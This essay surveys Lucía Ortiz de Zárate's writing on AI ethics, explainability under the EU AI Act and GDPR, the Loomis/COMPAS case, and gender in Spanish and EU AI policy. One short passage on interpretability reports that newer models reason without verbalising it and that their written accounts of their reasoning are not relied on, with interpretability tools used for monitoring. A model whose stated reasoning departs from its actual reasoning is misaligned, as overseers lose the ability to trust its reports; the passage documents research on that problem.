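# Lucía Ortiz de Zárate on AI ethics, explainability and governance

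## Her career and the European debate she joined

Lucía Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo is a Spanish philosopher who studies the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and its use by governments. She has worked in a political science department at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. Most of her known writing on AI appeared between 2021 and 2023, while the European Union was turning ethical guidelines into a law. She writes about the explanations citizens can expect when AI is used in a decision about them, the place of gender in AI policy, how public officials understand the technology, and the use of AI to steer people's behaviour.

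Her training began in the sciences. She has degrees in physics and philosophy, according to Macho Stadler (2025), in *Propuestas para una inteligencia artificial feminista*, a post on a University of the Basque Country blog about women in science. The Org's *Lucía Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo*, an undated profile page, adds astrophysics. *Ortiz De Zarate Alcarazo, Lucia*, a publication record kept by Consorcio Madroño, a group of Madrid university libraries, lists a 2016 conference paper from that period on a catalogue of O-type stars, which are very hot and massive. She is third of more than a dozen authors on the paper. The Org is also the only source for her research stays at the Harvard Kennedy School and the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, and for her place on the editorial team of *Eunomía*, a Spanish journal on legal culture.

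Public profiles differ on whether she has a doctorate. The Org's undated entry lists one in law, government and public policy from the Universidad Autónoma but also describes her as a predoctoral researcher, so it may only be naming the programme she enrolled in. Science Media Centre's *Lucía Ortiz de Zárate*, also undated, describes her as a predoctoral researcher in the ethics and governance of AI in the Department of Political Science and International Relations. The only firmly dated statement, from Macho Stadler on 7 September 2025, also describes her as predoctoral and lists a second position as associate researcher at the Círculo de Bellas Artes, a cultural centre in Madrid, where she works on technoscientific failure. On that evidence, she had not finished her doctorate by then. Her thesis subject and her post in 2026 remain unconfirmed.

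### From human essences to AI policy

The earliest philosophical article in her record, *El transhumanismo o el fin de las esencias* (Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, 2020), concerns human enhancement. She wrote it while at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid. It discusses the dispute between transhumanists, who want technology to extend human capacities without any fixed limit, and "(bio)conservatives", who fear that this would end the human species. Transhumanists such as the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom hold that there is no human essence to protect, so people may reshape themselves as they choose. Their opponents' argument depends on there being a human essence, and she considers the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama the best known of these opponents.

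Fukuyama defines human nature statistically, as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come more from genes than from surroundings. Average height, for example, changes with diet, as it did in Japan after the Second World War, but genes limit the range of possible heights, and a person who eats far too little will die rather than keep getting shorter. Restoring a blind person's sight stays within such limits, while giving someone a hawk's eyesight exceeds them. Fukuyama argues that beneath these variable traits is an essence he calls Factor X, the whole complex of reason, language, emotion, sociability and moral choice, and he bases equal human dignity on it. Transhumanists also believe in equal dignity, so in his view they cannot discard this essence without undermining their own belief.

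Her own contribution is to compare this with Aristotle, whom several (bio)conservatives invoke. For Aristotle, a living thing is a compound of matter and form. The essence of a human being lies in the form, the soul, which is a single principle that organises the body and gives it an end. The (bio)conservatives instead offer a collection of traits, often based on genes, and she argues that genes cannot serve as an Aristotelian form. They are material that the organism uses, and they do not direct it towards an end. A corpse keeps its DNA although the person has gone. Genes also differ in detail between individuals, whereas an essence has to be common to all. Transhumanists reply that if humanity is only a collection of traits, nothing would be lost by altering their proportions. She finds this reply the more coherent of the two positions and concludes that the philosophical debate leans towards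 the transhumanists.

The argument works against a particular borrowing from Aristotle, but it does less damage to Fukuyama, who could give up Aristotle and keep his conclusion. A language's features might also have been different, yet its speakers can still have good reason to preserve it. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo doesn't think transhumanism is sound either, because its proponents deny that there is a human nature while defending the right to manipulate it, and stress how much culture forms people while writing a surprising amount about genetic modification. She also accepts that people may legitimately oppose enhancement on other grounds, as socialist humanists do when they ask whether it would deepen inequality. Her later writing on AI is much closer to that concern than to the metaphysics of human nature.

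The article closes by predicting that once some children have enhanced intelligence, no parent would refuse it to theirs, so opponents are probably fighting something inevitable. This argument is about competition between families and has little to do with essences. Such competition is a familiar reason for passing a law that binds everybody.

By 2025 she had grown wary of such talk, at least about AI. In a lecture on 15 May of that year, summarised by Macho Stadler, she described society as technologically sleepwalking and warned that talk of AI as inevitable or neutral leads to inaction. She did not consider neutrality desirable anyway, since everyone speaks from a particular position. She proposed a "feminist AI" that combines a critical attitude towards technology, representative data and diverse teams of programmers.

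In 2022, between the article and the lecture, she published a chapter on Thomas Kuhn, the American historian and philosopher of science who held that science moves through revolutions in which one framework replaces another. Its title lists discontinuity, irrationality and incommensurability among the implications of such revolutions. Incommensurability is the lack of a common measure for judging rival frameworks. She had already used the idea in the transhumanism article, where she suggests it may explain why the (bio)conservatives fall short of Aristotle's standard.

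Her publications on AI policy start in 2021 with *Feminist perspectives to artificial intelligence*, a comparison of EU and Spanish policy that she wrote with Ariana Guevara-Gómez and J. Ignacio Criado. *Explicabilidad (de la inteligencia artificial)* (Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, 2022) discusses the explanations that AI systems should give the public. In 2023 she published a journal article on AI and nudging (steering people's behaviour while leaving them free to choose otherwise) and an essay on freedom, feminism and ecology in AI ethics. That year the magazine *Revista de Occidente* also published her interview with the sociologist of technology Judy Wajcman and her essay on gender bias, *Sesgos de género en la inteligencia artificial* (Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, 2023).

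Ortiz de Zárate's Consorcio Madroño record, last updated on 24 September 2025, lists no publications after 2023. But it omits a survey of public officials that she carried out with Criado and a 2021 text with Guevara-Gómez that she cites in her own work, so the gap after 2023 is weak evidence that she stopped publishing. The record also lists one research project, from 2022, on security and defence in the age of "algorithmic governance", a term she uses throughout her work. Alfonso Jesús Iglesias Velasco led the project on a budget of about 3,000 euros.

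### Algorithmic governance

Algorithmic governance is government that uses algorithms in services, paperwork and decisions about citizens. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo takes the term from earlier writers and treats the shift to it as a new paradigm for the public sector. Under this paradigm, software would process people's claims, advise officials on their decisions, and help run services in health, justice and employment.

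Governments have for decades used conventional algorithms, which follow steps that a programmer wrote. Learning systems are newer, and they form some of their rules from patterns they find in large quantities of data. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo points out that these methods would have been of little use twenty years earlier because there was too little data, and that the digitisation of public administration, where governments hope to use these systems, now supplies some of that data.

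She lists the usual advantages: greater efficiency, personalized services available at any hour, and earlier detection of problems. She reports these as expectations, not results. Spain and most other members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, already had plans to promote AI when she wrote.

She sets the expectations against a list of dangers that had become standard in AI ethics by then, including bias, opacity, loss of privacy and the difficulty of holding anyone to account. She adds "technological determinism", which normally means the belief that technology drives social change by its own logic. She uses the term for the danger that algorithmic recommendations could come to shape people's lives so heavily that their freedom of choice shrinks without their noticing.

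She illustrates racial bias with the case of Eric Loomis, in which an American court used COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. She says the court convicted a black man on the program's estimates, and that race was found years later to be one of the variables in the calculation. In fact, COMPAS does not take race as an input, and the judge consulted its score at sentencing, after Loomis had pleaded guilty. The dispute over race and COMPAS is about unequal error rates between black and white defendants, which can arise from other variables that vary with race. This strengthens her general point, because it means that deleting the sensitive variable does not solve the problem.

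She gives the most space to accountability. She argues that liberal democracies depend on being able to make those responsible for an error answer for it before a court, the public or a political body, and that AI makes it harder to identify who is responsible. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian who was crossing with the light in his favour, she asks whether the passenger, the engineers, the company that sold the car or the government that allowed it on the road should answer for the death. She raises the same question about a doctor who prescribes the wrong treatment because the system assisting with the decision failed. Both examples involve several people who can each blame someone else, and the same problem can arise when a public office buys software from a supplier.

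### Trustworthy AI and the AI Act

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo dates the European Commission's work on a common framework to 2018. In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the Commission published non-binding ethics guidelines, whose central term was "trustworthy AI". A system is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is mostly technical and requires the system to work properly and withstand cyberattacks. Lawfulness means compliance with the law, and in early 2022 she had in mind a regulation that was still a proposal.

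The Commission had put forward that proposal, the AI Act, in April 2021. The Act matches the rules to the risk of each use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct and treats them worse for it in unrelated matters. High-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits, must meet strict requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content. Most other software, such as spam filters, carries no new obligations. Negotiators for the EU institutions reached a provisional deal in December 2023. According to Science Media Centre, the deal limited the use of biometric identification by security forces, included rules for generative models such as ChatGPT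 and provided for fines of up to 35 million euros. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the Act in 2024, and it entered into force that August.

The Act regulates uses of AI, so it contains no general ban on opaque algorithms. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo wrote in 2023 that the EU prohibits "black box" algorithms, whose steps even their engineers cannot trace, and she left them out of her discussion of bias for that reason. No such ban existed then either. A company may lawfully screen job applicants with a neural network that nobody can fully trace if the system meets the Act's high-risk duties, which include enough transparency for its users to interpret the output. European citizens are therefore likely to encounter some of the systems she left out.

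The ethical part of trustworthy AI consists of four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Her 2022 article explains each of them, and her readings are sometimes stricter than the law that followed. In her account, respect for autonomy requires a ban on AI meant to manipulate or coerce people into acting against their will. She is most concerned about subliminal influence, which people cannot resist because they are unaware of it. Prevention of harm covers moral as well as physical injury, and she concludes that it requires firm protection of personal data and a ban on autonomous weapons. The AI Act does not include such a weapons ban because it excludes military uses from its scope.

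Substantive fairness requires an equal distribution of the benefits and burdens of AI, measures in proportion to their aims, and systems that do not discriminate, with special care for groups that already suffer discrimination. Procedural fairness requires that when a decision involving AI goes wrong, it is possible to review the whole process and establish who is responsible. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo calls fairness the broadest of the four principles and says that it includes the others. The guidelines list the principles separately and say that conflicts between them should be expected, as when the police use prediction to prevent crime in ways that restrict people's liberty. Treating all the principles as part of fairness makes such conflicts harder to see, because the loss of liberty and the prevented crime both count as fairness, and the principle doesn't specify how to weigh them.

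The remaining principle is explicability (*explicabilidad* in her Spanish), more commonly called "explainability" in English. She judged it probably the least known and least explored of the four, although courts and moral philosophers had long asked people to explain their actions. She also noted that the EU had made it a condition of trust without defining it precisely. According to the guidelines, processes should be transparent and decisions should be communicated clearly, and a person may be unable to contest a decision without an explanation.

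## What explainability means, why it matters and when it is owed

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo addressed the missing definition in her 2022 article, where she asks what explainability is, why explanations matter, when they are owed and what kinds there are. Much of the article surveys other people's research, a good deal of it by computer scientists. She is interested in what that research means for a citizen dealing with a public office that uses AI.

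### A term with several meanings

Researchers use several words for the same idea, including interpretability, comprehensibility, intelligibility and legibility, and some treat them all as synonyms. The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, whom Ortiz de Zárate quotes, define interpretability as the ability to explain a system or present it in terms people can understand. Many writers would define explainability the same way, but others require more. Ortiz de Zárate takes from Aniek Markus and colleagues the view that a system is interpretable if people can understand it, but explainable only if what they understand is also true of the system. For example, a bank might tell a woman that it refused her a loan because of her income, when its software rejected her because of her postcode. She would understand the reason she was given, but it would be false.

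A system is transparent when people can see its data, its algorithms and the steps that led to a result. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo considers transparency necessary for explainability but not sufficient, because someone still has to translate computer language into human language. For example, a bank that published its entire program would be transparent even to applicants who could not understand it. The constitutional lawyer Cotino Hueso, in *Transparencia y explicabilidad de la inteligencia artificial*, also treats transparency as essentially a means to other ends.

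She adopts the definition from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, because 193 states had endorsed it. Under this definition, explainability means making a system's results intelligible, along with the input, output and behaviour of each algorithmic part and its contribution to the result. Endorsement by so many governments is a good reason to use a definition in policy, but it doesn't show that the definition is complete. This one doesn't explicitly require the explanation to be true to the system. She returns to that idea later as "precision", but treats it as a matter of degree, so the bank that gave a false reason would only score badly on it.

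### Why explanations matter

Her first reason is that knowing the chain of causes inside a system, which she says has little value in itself, lets engineers find out whether the data or the algorithm was at fault and repair it. For that they need traceability, the ability to follow the whole process back from the result.

The same knowledge supports accountability, which she describes, following the political scientist Andreas Schedler, as the justification of the exercise of power. Citizens have a right to information, which those who govern have a duty to disclose. She returns to the self-driving car that kills a pedestrian crossing legally, and argues that anyone can be held to account only if investigators can find the failure behind the fatal decision. She concludes that explainability must be legally required for some uses of AI.

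"Only" is too strong. A legislature can make manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause even if no one can identify the faulty component, and a victim's family may be better off under that rule than under one that requires an explanation before compensation. Finding the failure, such as a camera that missed the pedestrian in low sun, also doesn't determine who should answer for it. An explanation helps most where the law already assigns responsibilities.

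Of her reasons for explainability, she is most cautious about trust. She thinks it reasonable to expect that people will trust systems they can understand, and she wants high trust because public services that use AI will work badly without it. But she adds that trust often depends on prejudice and mental shortcuts, such as what people already think of the institution using the system. She also cites *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021), which offers evidence against her expectation.

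Their evidence comes from a study they ran with colleagues. Participants, some with a background in AI and some without, watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots behaved identically except in how they "thought out loud". One explained its moves in ordinary language and gave justifications, another used ordinary language without justifications, and the third recited numbers. These were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how good each available action was, but nobody told the participants what the numbers meant or which action each one referred to.

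People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers more than was warranted. Those with a background in AI associated mathematics with logical thought and rated the robot they understood least as more intelligent. Many of them also expected to act on the numbers later, although Q-values do not show why one action is better than another. Those without that background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them.

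Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo reports that the highest trust came from an "analytical explanation" in mathematical and computational language. But this consisted of unlabelled numbers, which hardly amount to an explanation, and Ehsan and Riedl present the trust they produced as a harm that designers should guard against. This weakens the case for explaining systems in order to build trust. If a public office wants citizens to trust its software, it may do better with impressive figures than with an honest account of how often the software is wrong. Citizens need to trust the system when it deserves trust, and the study offers no evidence that explanations bring this about. The philosopher Páez (2025), in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, calls the belief that transparency fosters trust something of an a priori assumption.

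She lists three more reasons why explainability matters. Developers need to understand a system's behaviour to move it successfully to a new setting. For example, a diagnostic program that has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner would fail at the next hospital. Citizens have a right to be informed, which some lawyers extend to a legal right to an explanation. And people need to know how a system works to judge whether its decisions are ethical and, where necessary, set other principles for it. In her conclusion, she concedes that researchers still lack evidence on how explanations affect accountability and trust, and that nobody has settled who should judge whether an explanation is good enough.

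### The refused loan

What counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo contrasts telling your partner why you didn't take the rubbish out with explaining how a star evolves. An everyday explanation suits one listener and one moment, while a scientific one has to be precise and hold for a whole community of researchers. She places explanations of AI for the public halfway between, since they must be both easy to follow and rigorous.

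Her main example comes from the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues. A bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because the applicant earns €30,000 a year, and that it would have granted the loan at €45,000 or more. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to be different for the decision to change. She uses the example only to illustrate that form, but it can also illustrate the rest of her typology.

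She first distinguishes experts from citizens. The bank's engineers could receive the program itself, while the applicant needs a sentence in ordinary language. She notes in a footnote that an engineer who applies for a loan is a citizen for that purpose.

Explanations for citizens vary in precision and completeness. Precision is how closely the explanation matches the way the system works, so a bank's "your income was below €45,000" is more precise than "your income was too low", provided that €45,000 is the true threshold. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. The bank's explanation covers income but leaves out whatever else the software uses, such as debts or missed payments. A fuller explanation would list all of these but would probably have to be vaguer about each. Ortiz de Zárate accepts this trade-off and thinks it can be right to favour either precision or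 completeness, depending on the case.

Her last distinction is between descriptive explanations of how a system works and justificatory explanations of why it reached a result. A descriptive explanation of the loan might be that the software adds points for income, subtracts them for debt and compares the total with a pass mark. The €45,000 sentence is justificatory in her sense because it gives the criterion. She reports that specialists tend to favour justificatory explanations, which have worked well in other fields, but thinks it is too early to say whether citizens prefer them for AI. People may want one kind of explanation from software that helps with their tax return and another from software that helps their doctor diagnose them.

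"Justificatory" is too strong a word for the bank's sentence, which tells the applicant which criterion the bank applied but gives no reason to think it fair. The sentence would be the same if €45,000 were far more than the repayments require, or if that threshold excluded most of the women who apply. It may also leave out other ways to get a loan, since paying off a car might have worked as well as earning €15,000 more.

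The example also casts doubt on her claim that transparency is necessary. Anyone able to submit test applications could find the threshold by raising the income a little each time until the answer changed. They could do this without seeing the data or the algorithm, or "without opening the black box", as the title of the article by Wachter and colleagues puts it. Her claim holds for explanations of a system's internal workings, which UNESCO's definition covers.

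### Code as an explanation for experts

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo says that experts can be given the code itself, without filtering or interpretation, because they know the language the system works in. She is right about a program that adds and subtracts points, because an engineer can read the rule, find the line with the pass mark and change it.

A neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The network's learning is stored in those numbers, called weights, and a large model has billions of them. An engineer with the code and all the weights can reproduce the loan refusal exactly and still not know why it happened. The research field of interpretability exists because experts cannot read these systems directly.

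The field's tools can mislead experts too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues note that, similarly, several common AI interpretability methods, including those that score how much each input contributed to a result, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their weights are still random. A bank's analyst could get a convincing chart of the importance of income from such a network. Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against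 rival explanations.

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving particular problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. He also says that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, which is a reason not to rely on what a model writes about its own reasoning. His team can now translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools for monitoring, but the team does not think them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

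Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire is less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, he argues that networks are far easier to understand than most of his colleagues believe. From preliminary checks of one large language model, he estimates that about 90% of the units examined have one main function and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. He offers this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, researchers reach that understanding by watching the network run and experimenting on it, so experts also need the interpretation that Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo reserves for citizens. Knowing what each unit detects is also not enough to explain why a particular applicant was turned down.

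### Loomis and the secret formula

Ortiz de Zárate uses the case of Eric Loomis to illustrate racial bias, but it is a better example of a missing explanation. Her source is a 2020 newspaper article; the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) gives a fuller account. Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. When the judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. The judge later said that he would have passed the same sentence without the rating.

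Loomis objected on appeal that the formula was secret, that the score rested on data about groups and that it took gender into account. He did not object on grounds of race. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, which published its analysis of COMPAS two months before the judgment, stated that race is not one of the program's questions. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (2016), an article in the trade magazine Today's General Counsel, lists the topics of the 137 questions, which include criminal history, age, employment, education, social life and drug use, and race is not on the list.

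ProPublica found a racial disparity in COMPAS's mistakes. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis and argued that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for either group. Both findings can be true. Statisticians have since proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be equal on both measures.

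Loomis could see the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history in his report, including that he had been arrested 12 times, and he could have corrected any mistakes. He could not see how the program turned the answers into a score, because Northpointe treated the weighting as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that due process did not entitle him to see the weighting. It ordered instead that judges who receive a COMPAS score also be warned that the weighting is secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and that it needs constant monitoring. The court also barred judges from making the score the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. In Ortiz de Zárate's terms, Loomis had part of the transparency he needed, but was given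 neither a "how" nor a "why".

The case also bears on how she ranks the EU's four principles. In her conclusion, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo says that explainability supports the others and that it is hard to imagine fair or harmless AI without it. Earlier she says that fairness contains all the rest. These claims are compatible. A fair trial includes the right to see the evidence, and the fairness of the verdict also depends on that right. ProPublica's work disproves her stronger claim, that explainability has to come first, because its reporters found the disparity from scores and later arrests, without the formula. A perfectly clear rule can also be unjust, as when a bank refuses every woman who applies. Loomis lacked the means to argue that the program had misjudged him in particular, and no table of error rates could have given him that.

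### When the law requires an explanation

Explanations take time and effort, so Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo does not want them for every system. According to her, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act made explainability compulsory in eight areas and, at least in principle, nowhere else:

1. biometric identification and categorisation of people
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
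4. employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment
5. essential public and private services and benefits
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

In other cases, Ortiz de Zárate recommends explanations where they would be useful, particularly when a public office first introduces AI and citizens are most wary of it.

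The proposal gave citizens less than this suggests. Its Article 13 required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret their output, and a user was the organisation operating the system. In the loan example, the user is the bank, and the applicant had no claim to anything under Article 13. The proposal also listed particular uses within each of the eight areas, so a school's timetabling software was not high-risk merely because it was used in education. Outside these areas, the high-risk category also included AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

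The final Act keeps the eight headings in its Annex III but changes the uses under them. It exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those doing a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. Article 13 now calls the organisation operating a system the "deployer" and requires instructions that help the deployer interpret the system's output and, where applicable, explain it. A new Article 86 adds the right to an explanation that Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo had attributed to the proposal. A person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply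 to critical infrastructure, so it covers seven of her eight areas, and other laws can make further exceptions.

Article 86 covers the refused loan because Annex III lists credit scoring. It does not cover her two leading examples of accountability, self-driving cars and systems that recommend treatments to doctors. Self-driving cars come under separate vehicle legislation, and the treatment systems are usually high-risk because they are medical devices, rather than because Annex III lists them.

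The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already in force when she wrote, was a second source of rights. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. She reported a dispute over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Several legal scholars argued that it did, but Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed because the regulation mentions obtaining an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding by itself.

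In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in favour of the right. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good. The court held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

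The judges also said that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company "actually applied", so it has to be true, which UNESCO's definition does not require. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo likewise says that raw code explains nothing to a citizen. The judges added that it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, as her €45,000 example does.

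The ruling differs sharply from Wisconsin's on secrecy. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

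The GDPR right is not limited to the eight areas on the AI Act's list. It could, for example, help a tenant whom a letting platform rejects automatically, although the list does not include private renting. But it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A loan applicant can rely on it if the bank's software refuses the loan by itself. If a loan officer weighs the software's score with other evidence before refusing, the GDPR right may not apply, and the applicant would then rely on Article 86 for an explanation.

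## Her studies of policy documents and of public officials

A right to an explanation helps people after a decision has gone against them, but officials make many of the choices behind that decision much earlier, when they write a strategy, buy software or name a chatbot. In 2021 and 2022, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo and colleagues published two studies of how officials understand AI. One examines gender in European and Spanish policy documents, and the other surveys the people who run IT departments in Spanish local government.

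Both studies rely on the idea of a technological frame, from a 1994 article by the management scholars Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash. A frame is the set of assumptions, expectations and knowledge that members of an organisation use to understand a technology. It covers what they think the technology is (its nature), why they adopt it (strategy) and how they mean to use it (use). Council staff who think of a chatbot as a cheap switchboard will probably check how fast it answers, while staff who think of it as the council's public face may also ask what impression it gives.

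### Gender in 23 documents

Guevara-Gómez, de Zárate-Alcarazo and Criado (2021), in *Feminist perspectives to artificial intelligence*, examined what EU institutions and the Spanish government assumed, expected and knew about AI in relation to gender. They combined the concept of technological frames with the distinction that Wendy Faulkner, a feminist scholar of technology, draws between gender in technology and gender of technology. Gender in technology is the way gender roles shape a technology's design, which then reinforces those roles, as when engineers train face recognition mostly on pictures of men. Gender of technology is the masculine or feminine character attached to a device, as when a voice assistant has a woman's name.

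The study covers 19 EU documents and four Spanish ones from 2018 to 2020. The EU texts came from the Commission, its expert group on AI and its monitoring service, AI Watch. The Spanish ones were a research strategy, the national AI strategy, the Digital Spain 2025 plan and the record of a parliamentary session in which a secretary of state explained the AI budget. Each author coded all 23 documents by hand, and then they checked the results together. They looked for explicit references to gender, such as "women" or "feminist", and for 11 terms they counted as implicit references, including justice, fairness, inclusion, diversity and empowerment.

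No definition of AI in the documents mentioned gender. The Commission's first definition, in 2018, did not make clear that people shape AI, but by 2019 the expert group was describing AI systems as "designed by humans". Guevara-Gómez and colleagues welcome the change, because they expect officials who see AI as a human product to pay more attention to human rights, including equality. The omission of gender from the definitions is the least troubling of their findings, because a definition of AI only needs to settle which systems count as AI.

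Gender appeared more often among the reasons for adopting AI. Three of the four Spanish documents mentioned it explicitly. In the national strategy, for example, the government listed the gender gap among the social problems that AI could help with, along with the digital divide and the ecological transition. The EU's expert group wrote that AI could help achieve the United Nations' development goals, "such as promoting gender balance".

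The practical measures covered data, skills and oversight. The Commission considered a duty to use data that properly represent gender and ethnicity. Its experts recommended gender training for science teachers, funding to close the confidence gap between girls and boys at school, and audits that would let authorities and outside bodies find unfair bias. Spain planned digital training for women and support for start-ups led by women. It also required AI developed under its research strategy to avoid gender bias.

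All these measures concern gender in technology. The authors found nothing about stereotypes in chatbots or voice assistants, although many Spanish administrations had introduced chatbots during the 2020 lockdown to answer medical questions. They write, without giving a count, that most of these chatbots had a woman's name, voice or way of speaking.

In her 2023 essay for *Revista de Occidente*, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo lists six chatbots with women's names from Spanish public bodies. The social security service has ISSA, which has a smiling face and long eyelashes. Murcia's city council has Rosi, the Valencian government has Carina, the University of Alcalá has Isidra, and Madrid's Complutense University has Carol. Her own university named its assistant Ada, after the mathematician Ada Lovelace, and she remarks that a street, a classroom or a library was evidently not good enough for Lovelace.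 The examples show that public bodies were still giving chatbots women's names more than two years after the national strategy, but not how common the practice is, since she does not say how many public chatbots have a man's name or a neutral one.

### What the coding can show

The list of implicit references is too broad. Under the authors' rule, a document is gender-sensitive if it mentions gender or calls for AI to promote values such as justice, inclusion or shared benefits. Almost any text on AI ethics would qualify. Even a document that just repeated the EU's four ethical principles, with no consideration of women, would qualify because one of the principles is fairness. The authors even see potential for a gender perspective in Spain's new Data Office because of a promise of "inclusive" AI that does not mention gender. They also complain that the documents never define "justice" or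 "equality", which is a good reason not to count those words as references to women.

Their conclusion that both the EU and Spain have gender-sensitive policies is therefore weak wherever it depends on the implicit terms. The finding about chatbots is much stronger, because their coding scheme had a category for any text about avoiding stereotypes in how AI is presented, even if it didn't mention gender, and they found none.

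Policy documents are also poor evidence of practice. Spain's interior ministry uses the VioGén program to estimate how much danger a woman faces from a violent partner. Karagianni (2025), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act through a Gender Lens*, reports criticism that VioGén's criteria miss the complexity of individual cases and so misclassify victims. Researchers would have to compare the program's ratings with what later happened to the women to find such a fault, which they could not do by reading AI strategies.

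Guevara-Gómez and colleagues call their study exploratory and accept that documents cannot capture everything that influences policy. They would have liked stronger empirical data and more countries. They also acknowledge the limits of defining gender as a matter of women and men, which they did because it is the mainstream approach in feminist theory. A strategy that did a great deal for women but ignored transgender people would not be marked down under that definition. Guevara-Gómez later studied national AI strategies and gender alone in *Estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial* (2023).

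### The request for an openly feminist policy

None of the 23 documents contained the word "feminism", and the authors suspect that officials avoided it to keep AI from becoming a partisan subject. They want the EU to adopt an openly feminist policy, with more explicit references to gender, new rules on AI and gender, and attention to the names and voices of devices as well as to data. They argue that general commitments to ethics had not stopped public bodies from presenting their assistants as women, and that if policymakers name the problem, more people will recognise it and action will be more likely.

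They also want the EU to say whether its policies are about sex or gender. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of sex, while the AI documents refer only to gender. The difference matters, for instance, when the organisers of a coding course for women have to decide who may enrol.

The authors do not compare openly feminist policies with others, so they have no evidence that calling a policy feminist would change what officials do. The label could also lose votes. Karagianni reports that early drafts of the AI Act left out gender equality largely because Poland objected to the term, and Baroni and Padovani (2025) describe efforts to weaken feminist voices as highly visible across Europe. A rule that public bodies may not give their chatbots a female character by default would address the authors' main example, and a government could support it without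 calling itself feminist.

### Sweden, and Amazon's recruitment tool

In another 2021 text, a report for the Spanish think tank Fundación Alternativas, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo and Guevara-Gómez added Sweden to the comparison. The report distinguishes gender bias in data from gender bias that designers introduce, and links the second to how few women work in the field. Women were 12% of the authors at the main machine-learning conferences. *Galatea o el problema de género en la inteligencia artificial*, an article in Fundación Telefónica's magazine Telos, summarises parts of the report.

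Telos ranks Sweden first in Europe in using AI against gender discrimination. One Swedish project looks for stereotypes in popular culture, and another aims to reduce bias in the funding of new businesses. Others look for unequal pay in company records or for signs of violence against women in emergency calls. These projects use AI to find discrimination, which the journal article mentions only as a general hope. Telos describes the projects' aims but gives no results. Some also have drawbacks, since software that searches social media for threats against women has to read everyone else's posts too.

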